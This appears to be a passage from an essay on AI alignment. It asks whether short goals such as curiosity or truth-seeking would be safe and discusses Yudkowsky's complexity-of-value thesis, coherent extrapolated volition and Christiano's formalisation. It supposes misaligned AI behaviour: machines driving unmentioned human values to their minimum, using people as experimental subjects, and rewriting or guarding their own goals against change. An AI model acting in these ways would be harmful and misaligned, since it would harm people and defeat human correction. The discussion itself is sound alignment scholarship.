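Musk does not present this as a guarantee. In July 2025, Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported that Musk believed AI would "most likely" be good for mankind and wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't. A year later he told staff at Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays these remarks from The Information and objects that it can hardly matter who builds AI first if nobody will be in control. It could matter if the builder chooses the machine's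 terminal values and the machine keeps them. Landymore does not report Musk making this argument, which would depend heavily on what a curious machine would do with people.

"Truth-seeking" can mean answering truthfully or having the terminal value of understanding the universe. When Musk calls Grok a "maximum truth-seeking" AI, he mostly seems to mean that it gives blunt answers, to judge from IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Praises Grok's Unfiltered Response as 'Based' in Viral Exchange*. A machine can answer truthfully without wanting to learn more, and honesty doesn't require it to take over a planet. The goal of understanding the universe, however, applies to the whole future, and there is always more to find out. Its consequences for people also depend on who does the understanding. In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Musk told Nikhil Kamath that the point of a collective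 consciousness is to "increase our understanding" of the universe. If "our" means human beings, the goal refers to humans and can be met only while they are alive, but if any mind counts, a machine that knows all of physics can satisfy it in a world without people.

A designer would also have to define curiosity, and the obvious definitions have very different consequences for people. A machine rewarded for predicting correctly would do better in a duller universe without people, who are among the harder things to predict. If it were rewarded for being surprised, it would not need people, because the flips of a fair coin would never become predictable. Rewarding learning, meaning improvement in the machine's predictions, would be best for people, because human behaviour is neither trivial nor random and so offers a lot to learn. But the reward shrinks as the machine learns, and it is unlikely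 to learn as much from the eight-billionth person as it did from the first thousand.

Even with that definition, Musk assumes too readily that whatever is interesting is worth keeping. A machine that maximises knowledge has to compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy, such as telescopes, particle accelerators, or simulations of a million other species with histories of their own. People would have to be more informative than all of these, more informative alive than in a detailed record, and more informative free than in a laboratory. The last condition is especially doubtful. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating, and they breed them, alter their genes and dissect them. A machine trying to learn how language begins could learn a lot by raising children whom nobody ever spoke to.

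The best reply on Musk's behalf is that a curious machine would lose very little by sparing people. The Earth has about three millionths of the solar system's mass, and its living things are the result of billions of years of evolution that nobody could repeat exactly. The machine could study them while taking its materials from elsewhere, much as a scientist might leave a unique archaeological site undisturbed. This is a decent reason to expect it not to destroy the Earth before examining it. But a maximiser would try to avoid even a small loss, so after it had recorded all it could, people would still have to be worth more to its goal than the resources they took up. And for some time after the machine was built, most of the matter it could reach would be on Earth.

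Musk's later wording adds beauty to the goal, which might help. If beauty means what people find beautiful, the goal refers to people. Otherwise, it is unclear why the things the machine classifies as beautiful would include them.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Each of these goals seems to end badly for people in its own way, but there is a common mechanism. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse an agent whose goal mentions only some of the things that people care about. They make the following assumptions:

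- A state of the world $s$ consists of $L$ attributes, such as health or free time, and people want more of each. Their utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete. A state is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so having more of one thing leaves less room for the rest.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
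- The agent's goal depends on fewer than $L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those.
- The agent drives its goal as high as the constraint permits, or upwards without end if there is no maximum.

Their opening theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal doesn't mention will be at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the agent could lower it slightly to make room to raise an attribute the goal does mention. That would increase the agent's score, so the state would not be final.

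Their main theorem gives conditions for the damage to be unlimited. It requires that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states that are at least that good for people is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. Optimising any incomplete goal then eventually brings human utility down to $u$ or lower, however low $u$ is, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The converse holds too, so the condition cannot be weakened. It is met, for example, when utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, cost rises at some minimum rate, and each attribute adds less and less utility relative to its cost as it increases.

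Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the designers include only revenue and engagement in the goal. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens when the goal includes any other pair of these attributes. An incomplete goal can therefore look successful for some time before it does harm.

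**A toy example.** The following case is simpler than theirs. There are 100 units of a resource, of which $a$ go to research and $b$ to everything else that people need. Human utility is

$$U=\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b},\qquad a+b=100$$

An even split is best for people and gives them a utility of $\sqrt{50}+\sqrt{50}\approx 14.1$. An agent whose goal depends only on $a$ puts all 100 units into research, which gives people $\sqrt{100}+\sqrt{0}=10$. They lose about 29 per cent, which is bad but limited.

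Now let utility be $\ln a+\ln b$. The even split is still best and gives about 7.8. Utility falls to 4.6 with one unit left for $b$, to −4.6 with a ten-thousandth of a unit, and without limit as $b$ approaches zero. The agent does the same thing in both versions, but in the logarithmic version no amount of $a$ can compensate people for losing all of $b$, which fairly describes their need for food or air.

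If the agent instead maximised something people do not value at all, such as entropy, it would take resources from both $a$ and $b$, and the final utility would be zero even with square roots. Giving $b$ some weight in the agent's goal helps by an amount that depends on the shape of the functions. If utility uses square roots and the agent maximises $\sqrt{a}+0.1\sqrt{b}$, people get about one unit of $b$ and a utility of 10.9, barely better than if the goal had left $b$ out.

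A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), summarised the paper's theorem as saying roughly that an optimal agent will perform arbitrarily badly if the space contains an arbitrarily bad region. This is a little unkind but not wrong, since the loss in the toy example is unlimited only when utility has no lower bound. The useful part is the explanation that the agent goes to the bad region because everything people value uses up room that the goal could use instead. The meta-review also recorded doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

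### How much a goal would have to contain

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* does not indicate how long an adequate goal would be. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to put a lower bound on that length in bits. They first compare two robots. One has an untrained neural network and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen function of its camera images, so it will rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if its value to the designer falls below a threshold set somewhere between the values of these two outcomes. A goal taken from physics resembles the random function to the extent that nobody's preferences went into choosing it.

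Their bound on the information $I$ that the goal must contain about the designer's preferences is

$$I\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;d_{KL}\big(V^{\dagger}\,\|\,v\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the safety threshold, and $v$ is roughly the value that a capable agent would achieve with a random goal (the average plus half a standard deviation). The Kullback–Leibler divergence $d_{KL}$ measures in bits how different two biased coins are, one with probability $V^{\dagger}$ of heads and the other with probability $v$. For each outcome, a capable agent that tried to bring it about would have some chance of success, averaged over the worlds it might be in, and $p$ is the highest of these averages. The formula divides by $p$ because any one good outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the goal has to cover many alternatives.

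If the threshold is 0.5 and $v$ is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If the best chance of attaining any particular outcome is one in a million, the goal then needs at least 4 million bits. That is easy to store, but far too large for anyone who wants a goal of a few hundred bits. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger. In their example of an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a full record of future prompts, data and logs. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the goal would have to cover millions or billions of them.

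These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that knowing that one future is good gives no information about any other. Human preferences are not independent in this way, since someone who hates being burned on a Monday will also hate it on a Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward, but rewards are still independent between groups. A short goal is attractive because it might capture a regularity across all the groups. The theorem assumes that there are no such regularities, so it cannot show that human values lack them.

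### Which assumptions a defender could deny

Someone who favours one of these goals can deny that people and the goal compete for resources. Musk's argument about curiosity does this, since a machine gains nothing by neglecting people if it needs them alive and free to understand the universe. Vidal and Delahaye similarly point out that people can share information with very little loss, unlike oil. Today the assumption of competition is often false, since every research institute depends on people who need food and sleep. It becomes more plausible as machines take over the work, because a machine that could do everything people do with less matter would have no use for them as a means to its goal.

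Another assumption is that the agent pursues a fixed goal as far as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete goal does no such damage if the agent keeps every unmentioned attribute constant, though they admit it is hard to build an agent that protects a large and unknown set of things. People can also benefit if they keep replacing the goal with one that mentions the attributes they currently care about most, provided the machine changes the world slowly, wastes nothing and doesn't prevent them from altering its goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a goal with little information about its designer's preferences can improve on doing nothing if the agent optimises gently enough. These results don't help a defender who believes, as Hollerith seems to have, that the choice of goal is permanent.

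The agent might not keep its goal. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a designed superintelligence will end up harmless and useless. His example is a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle and scores 100 points minus one for each step, so a two-step solution scores 98. If the program can rewrite its own utility function to make every state worth infinity, it has no reason to move a block. Menezes argues that a superintelligence could defeat any protection human designers put around its utility function, so he expects all such machines to do this eventually.

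Omohundro's point that agents have reason to protect their goals counts against this. The program's current function values a solved puzzle more than an unsolved one, so the rewrite would attract only a machine whose goal is a high score in itself. Some machines might be like that. Tegmark also doubts that goals would last, and suggests that an AI could come to view its goal the way people who use contraceptives view their genes' "goal" of reproduction. But neither possibility is much comfort, because Menezes accepts that the usual dangers apply to machines cleverer than people but not yet clever enough to defeat the protection.

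Finally, a defender can accept the whole analysis but deny that human utility is the right measure. Someone who thinks that knowledge is what makes a world good will count the outcome in the toy example as a gain, because it contains 100 units of research where there might have been 50. Hollerith took a view of this kind, and no theorem about human utility could refute it. But Musk cannot consistently hold this view, nor can Vidal and Delahaye, so long as they recommend their goals partly because people would be safe.

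## The argument that good values cannot be made small

Defenders of a small goal would leave human values out because they require a long description. Yudkowsky agrees that the description is long, but he thinks the makers of a powerful agent have to get it into the machine somehow, because such an agent with a short goal would produce a future with almost nothing good in it.

Yudkowsky's thesis of complexity of value concerns an AI that must be complete from the start because it will learn nothing more by observing humans. He holds that the preferences of such an AI would need to contain a large amount of data, measured by description length, and that with only a small amount the AI "won't do acceptably right things in our universe".

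He also says the thesis is true if, given practical and morally acceptable ways of developing AI, there is no reliable way to find a short specification of the AI's object-level preferences that would achieve enough of the possible value. "Enough" could mean 90 per cent or even 20 per cent, so an imperfect short goal could refute the thesis, but only if someone could know beforehand that it would work. "Object-level" means that only direct specifications count.

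This goes further than the orthogonality thesis. An agent that wants only paperclips may be possible, but a good agent could still be easy to build if the right goal were hardly longer than "make diamonds". Yudkowsky supports his claim that it is hard with three others:

1. **Intrinsic complexity.** What people want from an AI consists of many independent facts, and no simple rule generates them.
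2. **Incompressibility.** Attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fail, and no simple instruction happens to bring about the same outcomes.
3. **Fragility.** Small errors in the description can destroy most of the value. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description might achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent.

Evidence that human values require a long description is not evidence that they are fragile. An encyclopaedia is long, but a few misprints do it little harm. A ten-digit telephone number contains only about 33 bits, and one wrong digit makes it useless.

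### Why the list might not get any shorter

William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake has more than a dozen entries, but some of them might turn out to be means to others. Yudkowsky checks this by imagining a powerful agent that wants only one of them. Someone who wants to make people happy, and has few ways to do it, may give them a little more freedom because that often works. An agent that cared only about happiness and could do almost anything would look for something that worked better. Yudkowsky expects it to end up with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

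Defining a single entry can also take a long list. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a designer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, which suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. The designer objects that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky calls this a very bad example that may still give the right intuition, and it does assume that the questions will continue.

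He contrasts values with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and fit the evidence. Evolution selected people for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and they later used the same abilities to work out general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that learns to behave well on a varied set of moral problems may still fail on the next one.

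Yudkowsky also argues more generally that we should expect every short principle to fail, because hardly any long strings have short descriptions. This would be a powerful argument if human values were like a record of coin tosses, but they may be more like the digits of pi, which a short program can generate. Which they resemble more depends on where they came from.

In his 2007 essay *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky argues that evolution left people with "a thousand shards of desire". A mother does not derive her love for her daughter from a more general principle, and her love for the girl's father is a separate value. He thinks compressing a human morality into a simple utility function is as hopeless as compressing a large computer file into ten bits, which can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities.

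The essay also describes how people defend such functions. Someone proposes that a superintelligence should maximise complexity, and a critic asks what will become of mothers' love for their children. The proposer answers that the machine will encourage it because family relationships are so complex. But a machine built to maximise complexity would look for something more complex. The proposer also has the justification backwards. If complexity were all that mattered to him, he would value a mother's love only because it is complex, and would stop valuing it if it became simpler. This argument applies to anyone who recommends a simple goal for its pleasant side effects, but not to Hollerith, who openly said that love mattered to him only as a means.

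### What psychology and neuroscience add

People are bad at reporting what they want. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenters then handed each man a photograph and asked why he had chosen it, but sometimes they secretly gave him the other one. Very few men noticed. The rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and some praised her smile. People are just as unaware of what drives their moral judgements, which the smell of fresh bread can shift.

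The brain also does not seem to keep a single value for each thing. Muehlhauser and Helm review evidence that one system repeats actions that brought a reward before, while another evaluates the outcomes a person imagines. The brain may add up separate values for an object's properties, and the total can depend on whether the person already owns the object.

These findings are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to write down human values by introspection. They are weaker evidence that a description of those values would be long, because people can follow a simple rule without knowing it. And hardly anyone would want an AI's goal to include the effect of fresh bread. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggest that people's values might become simpler and more consistent if they knew more and thought longer. They also consider that the system for imagined outcomes might contain a consistent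 utility function that habits keep people from acting on.

### What could go wrong with one value missing

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that the future will be almost worthless unless the goals that shape it inherit, in detail, human morals and the standards people use to revise them. He would still welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with purposes he could never understand, but he doesn't expect one to arise from a goal such as making paperclips.

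He compares an almost correct set of values to an almost correct telephone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has almost every human value but no desire to avoid repetition. It finds one superb experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach. The experience might include friendship, beauty and the joy of discovery, but nothing new ever happens. He thinks most possible agents would behave like this, and that people are unusual in wanting novelty for its own sake. An agent with time for a trillion experiences might try a million different ones, conclude that it was unlikely to find anything much better, and spend the rest of its time repeating the best one.

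A rule against repetition would not fix this. As *In Praise of Boredom* points out, people don't mind living under the same laws of physics every day, but they would mind playing the same level of a video game forever, even if the pixels changed colour slightly each time. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* has a similar example, a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building. The wisher has to rule out blowing up the building, then crumbling its walls until it has no boundaries, then having a rescue worker carry out her body after the fire, and so on.

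Fragility depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a future has ten good features, each with a score $x_i$ between 0 and 1. Its value might be their average or their product:

$$V_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_i\qquad\qquad V_{\text{product}}=\prod_{i=1}^{10}x_i$$

If nine features score 1 and a tenth, novelty, scores 0, their average is 0.9 but their product is 0. Yudkowsky claims that more than one human value works like a factor in a product, though he doesn't say that all do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem explains why an agent might drive a missing feature to its minimum, but not how bad that would be.

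In the discussion of the essay *What is human morals and metamorals?*, Robin Hanson asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that people call the result lucky because they judge it by the values they ended up with. Another reader compared human values to the 8,000 parts of the function the chess computer Deep Blue used to judge positions. The reader argued that anyone who lost those parts could rebuild them from the aim of winning at chess, and that human values might likewise be just details that serve survival. The reply was that if Deep Blue loved the 8,000 parts for their own sake, it would have no reason to prefer its programmers' aim.

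### Simple values after reflection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about these questions, agreed that people's apparent values are complex. But he thought their actual values might be those they would endorse after enough reflection, and he saw no particular reason for these to be complex. Some of what people do doesn't reflect their values, such as the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome, and Dai suspected that the same might be true of boredom. He got bored, but he couldn't find a good reason to turn boredom into a preference. When he asked himself why he disliked the idea of an easy, repetitive future, the only motive he could find was a wish to look like someone who enjoys a challenge.

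One commenter asked Dai whether he would also discard sympathy for other conscious humans. Dai said that if he thought about it long enough, he became unsure why he might want to keep it. Another commenter argued that few possible values are simple, and that a brain full of accidental detail was unlikely to have any of the simple ones. Dai replied that much of mathematics is simple, and that someone still had to show that the detail in the brain was relevant to what people ultimately want.

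A third commenter pointed out that even utilitarianism, which sounds like one rule, leaves much unspecified. Its followers have to decide whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether a machine feels more pleasure when it stores a larger number in a register, whether to maximise the total or the average, and how to compare infinite worlds. A full statement of the goal would therefore be longer than it sounds but, as Dai noted, not necessarily as long as a full account of human desires.

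I think Dai's objection is unanswered as a claim about what human values really are, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can settle his thesis without a well-specified theory of what makes values right. The objection is less useful to a designer, because even if the correct values have a short description, she can't write it into the machine without knowing which one it is. Dai hoped that someone might find it within a few decades.

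He also warned against assuming that a complex outcome must come from complex values. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might still develop physics, spacecraft and elaborate factories. The usual answer is that people care about the complexity of conscious minds and their societies, and that intricate machinery with nobody to experience it is no substitute, so a short goal would have to produce the right kind of complexity.

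Hedonists argue that pleasure alone is good, and that people value friendship, knowledge and the rest of Frankena's list because these bring pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm test such theories by imagining an immensely powerful genie that follows instructions completely literally. If you told it to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience. Because this outcome revolts people, Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people value more than pleasure.

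A committed hedonist can approve of this universe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports in *An even deeper atheism* that various friends of his endorse repeating the best experiences, or having them inside a machine. Revulsion is no argument against people who do not feel it, but they still need to define pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm describe research in which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to a sensation. A machine could maximise the gloss by making people feel wonderful while they lay motionless on the ground. If "pleasure" meant any reward signal, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest possible number.

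A machine told to produce only the good kind of happiness would have to distinguish it from the bad kind. *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property* compares this with teaching a machine to tell red objects from blue ones. A few examples might be enough for colours, but the boundary between good and bad happiness is far more irregular, even though goodness feels like a single quantity. A hedonist who sees no need to separate good happiness from bad may be able to use a short definition, which need not mention humans.

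### Whether most mistakes would be fatal

Roger Dearnaley, who has written about AI alignment, answers the telephone analogy in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*. The digits of a telephone number are all equally important and tell you nothing about the person who will pick up. Knowledge about how to treat people is different. If you memorised 99.99 per cent of a medical textbook but believed that large doses of strychnine cured colds, you would be a dangerous doctor. Most other errors of that size would only make you a slightly worse one. Similarly, a plane can crash if certain parts fail, but it won't crash because the seats, the galley or the entertainment system failed.

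Dearnaley therefore expects most of the description of human values, which he puts at a hundred million to a trillion bytes, to concern matters of secondary or tertiary importance. Good parents don't follow the ideal parenting book in every detail, and their children usually turn out fine. He thinks humans could even raise the children of an extinct alien species reasonably well from its books and recordings, especially once the children were old enough to say when something was wrong.

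Dearnaley's argument is convincing about most errors, but the number of errors also matters. In a description of a hundred million bytes, an accuracy of 99.9 per cent leaves 100,000 bytes wrong. If one byte in a hundred is essential and the errors fall at random, about 1,000 essential bytes will be wrong. The designers would have to identify the essentials and check them much more carefully than the rest. Dearnaley does require the designers to get the fundamentals right. He also assumes that the AI keeps trying to improve its understanding of human values, and that it makes no drastic changes to society before it understands those values well.

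Those conditions remove much of the disagreement. Yudkowsky's thesis is about an AI that learns nothing more from humans, whereas Dearnaley describes one that listens to their complaints. Yudkowsky also never claimed that every error would be fatal. They still disagree about how many would be, and neither has a way to count them.

### If small differences matter, people differ too

Carlsmith asks why such a general argument for the fragility of values should apply only to machines. Two utility functions can differ slightly but agree on almost every ordinary choice. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger space of options and picks the one that scores highest on one function. In that larger space the two functions may no longer be correlated, so the chosen option may score no better on the other function than one picked at random. This effect, "extremal Goodhart", is the closest thing to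 a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has seen, and it doesn't depend on either function belonging to an AI.

He borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several San Francisco train lines share a stretch of track before ending on opposite sides of the map. A passenger who stays on the shared stretch can take any of them. Similarly, moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. Followers of classical utilitarianism and of negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, may live very similar lives. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian would be content to leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure might each find the other's ideal universe worthless.

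Such differences might disappear if people knew more and thought longer. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Unless it is true, someone who believes that good values are extremely fragile should distrust everyone else with the future, and eventually his own later self, whose values may have changed after he read a book. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, and suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent with unlimited power. People with different values already live together, partly because none of them can impose their ideal world on the rest.

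People's values differ, which is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to have "human values". If value is extremely fragile, there may be no single set of human values to aim for, and the designers have to decide whose to use. If people could live happily in a future built on a stranger's values, then an AI's values don't have to match theirs exactly, and perhaps some of a machine's errors would be tolerable too. Two people may differ much less than a person and a machine do, but the argument from extreme optimisation doesn't establish how small a difference has to be to be tolerable.

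### Evolved values without a utility function

Even one person's values may not form a single target. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that evolution gave organisms a hierarchy of "vicarious selectors", mechanisms that reject a harmful action before it can kill. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. More recent selectors are more abstract, such as a person's ability to imagine the pain of touching a thorn bush and walk round it. These mechanisms work on different aspects of a situation and over different periods, and Heylighen holds that nothing combines them into one utility function.

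Heylighen uses shopping as an example. A buyer may care about a product's price, safety, beauty and sustainability, and about the effort it takes to get it. With 24 criteria, nobody could say exactly how a product scores on each, or whether safety matters three times as much as beauty or only one and a half times. The weights also change with the circumstances. He concludes that nobody can specify a complete utility function, because the variables interact to produce more outcomes than any physical computer could evaluate.

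Yudkowsky's claim is weaker. He thinks a utility function can have as many terms as it needs, so human values would be long but still possible to write down in principle. Dai gave a precise case of choices that resist this in the discussion of *Value is Fragile*. A program picks A when offered A or B, picks B when offered B or C, and picks C when offered C or A. A utility function over the three options would need

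$$U(A)>U(B)>U(C)>U(A)$$

which is impossible. Other readers answered that one can treat "A when the alternative was B" as an outcome in its own right. That always works, but it makes the function longer. With 24 options there are 276 possible pairs, and each might need its own entry.

Heylighen is right that context matters, but his argument from computing power proves less than he claims. A utility function can score outcomes by a rule instead of listing them one by one. "Count the paperclips" assigns a number to every possible future, including futures nobody could compute. The brain's selectors are finite too, so some finite program could describe what they do. The harder problem is that the selectors may disagree, and a designer who wanted one utility function would have to decide how to resolve that. Heylighen himself expects that nobody will program such values explicitly, and that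 language models will absorb them from human text.

### The goals that this leaves open

Yudkowsky's thesis counts against every short goal that tries to state directly what is good, but it does not imply that the instructions people write must be long. The thesis exempts "meta" solutions. When a reader asked what he meant by these, he gave as examples an AI that works out what people would want on reflection, one that learns from labelled examples and asks about ambiguous cases, and one that models what its users mean by their requests. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them.

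Such an approach might be wise even if human values could be stated briefly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article imagined that everyone was certain they wanted nothing but as much diamond as possible, and argued that they still would not be ready to commit irrevocably to one exact definition of what they wanted. The commenter doubted that the complexity of human values made much practical difference as long as people were not ready to make that commitment.

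Yudkowsky answered that it matters for modest tasks too. It would help greatly to have a simple and robust way to tell a machine to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars, or to pause when somebody presses the pause button. If even these instructions depend on a large part of human values, limiting the task does not avoid the problem.

Indirect goals can have the same fragility. If an AI learns a 1,000-byte description from examples, and no example depends on 50 of those bytes, it may learn the other 950 perfectly and still produce a worthless future. Yudkowsky's article lists as unsolved the problem of finding a simple rule for inferring humans' true values from observations of them.

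## A short goal that points to what people want

An indirect goal can be short and still serve complex values, because the complexity stays in the people it refers to. Yudkowsky proposed the best-known goal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). To show what a direct goal would miss, he imagines that human psychology is the sum of 245 drives and that a designer copies only ten of them, roughly, into a machine. The machine would ignore the other 235 and might keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. A goal that refers to whole people would cover all 245, including any that psychologists haven't discovered.

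Such a goal also allows for the possibility that its designers are wrong about morality. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of ancient Greeks giving orders to a superintelligence. They would have told it to promote personal virtues, perhaps including a glorious death in battle. They would have done better to tell it to do what they would want if they knew more and had heard more arguments.

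### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for that box. A friend who knows that the diamond is in box B wouldn't help Fred by giving him box A. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along.

Most people would say that Fred wants box B. They reach that answer by imagining a slightly different Fred, who knows where the diamond is, and reporting what he would choose. This gets harder as the imagined person becomes less like the real one. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and we ask what code he would want in a superintelligence. He would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer might be very different depending on how those years went. Even now, though, we can give part of the answer. Fred may not know what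 a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips.

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the advice about box B at once, but a conclusion he would reach only after centuries might baffle him. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred won't want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't.

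A person's volition can't be observed directly, so a designer has to define a procedure for working it out. Calling the procedure "extrapolation" doesn't guarantee that it finds what the person wants. Yudkowsky points out that one could use the same name for imagining Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoding the movements of its leaves.

### Coherent extrapolated volition, step by step

The proposal, usually shortened to CEV, is to do for humanity what the friend does for Fred.

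The AI starts from the volition of every human alive at the time, about six billion people in 2004. The programmers count for no more than anyone else.

**What the AI extrapolates.** It models each mind in as much detail as it needs and estimates what that person would want after four changes:

1. *Knowing more.* This is the change that takes Fred from box A to box B.
2. *Thinking faster,* which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that takes three ropes and a teddy bear.
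3. *Being more the person one wishes to be.* Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people. His mind shows that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition.
4. *Having grown up further together.* The AI extrapolates people in one another's company, because argument and friendship are part of how they improve.

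A person's own wishes also govern the procedure. A desire counts only if the person would want it to count.

The AI looks for wishes that many extrapolated people share, but a strong and settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity may outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. If people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody today could follow, Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill everybody's life with them. If volitions are too chaotic to predict, the AI must not guess. It should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down.

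Later in the essay, he reconsidered some of these rules. A system that demands compromise on everything is very hard to change, because people would have to compromise even on whether to drop the demand. He therefore moved the rules about degrees of agreement out of the core proposal and said they might return only if they did not block improvements.

Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic" that works out what code humanity would want to run next. It is not meant to be a permanent world government. The next code might be a short list of background rules, a legislature, a different AI or nothing at all. The first program therefore has to be good enough to find its replacement, but doesn't have to be perfect, which helps keep the goal short. Yudkowsky has opinions about what a pleasant future would include, but he leaves them out because each one would add complexity and might be wrong.

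The replacement could be terrible, so he considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. But a judge today might veto a good future, just as an American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have vetoed it because of interracial marriage.

### The four parts of a pointing goal

Any goal that refers an AI to what people want has to specify four things:

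1. **Locating the people.** The AI must pick out the right beings, or something reliably connected with them, from everything else in its world model.
2. **Reading their preferences.** It must get from brains, words or behaviour to what the people want.
3. **Extrapolating.** It must work out how those wants would change with knowledge and reflection, and know which changes count as improvements.
4. **Combining.** If it has consulted more than one person, it must turn many sets of wants into one decision.

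"Do what people would want on reflection" depends on all four parts but doesn't define them, and an error in any one can ruin the goal even if the others are right. For example, an AI that treats every habit as a wish will assume that a smoker wants to smoke, and even careful extrapolation will then build on that mistake.

CEV offers a lot on extrapolating and combining, but much less on locating and reading. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the essay describes what he wants an AI to do, not how to build one. He assumes an AI intelligent enough for people to teach it the task, and says that writing the procedure as an ordinary computer program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless".

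### Two attempts at a mathematical definition

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to specify such a goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises his plan as combining a mathematical model of a single human brain with a specified environment for it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains how this could work. The designers make detailed recordings of a volunteer's brain, and the goal refers to the simplest mathematical models that fit the recordings, so nobody has to write out a brain by hand. The modelled person is placed in a simple virtual environment containing a computer with unlimited speed and memory. She can think as long as she likes, run vast numbers of copies of herself to help, and design a better procedure if she doesn't trust this one. The AI's utility function is whatever she finally outputs.

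No physical computer could run this deliberation, but the definition doesn't require anyone to run it. Her output is a definite mathematical object, like the uncomputed digits of pi, and the AI acts on its best estimate of that output. The AI could be almost certain that she would reject a world of paperclips long before it knew what she would choose. She could also settle much more than ethics. In a later essay, *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano was not yet convinced that designers couldn't also delegate the theory of rational choice to an AI.

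Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, his formalisation was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. One weakness is that a model of the volunteer can fit every recording and still be slightly wrong. Over a million years of simulated thought, a slight error could lead the simulated person to conclusions the volunteer would never have reached.

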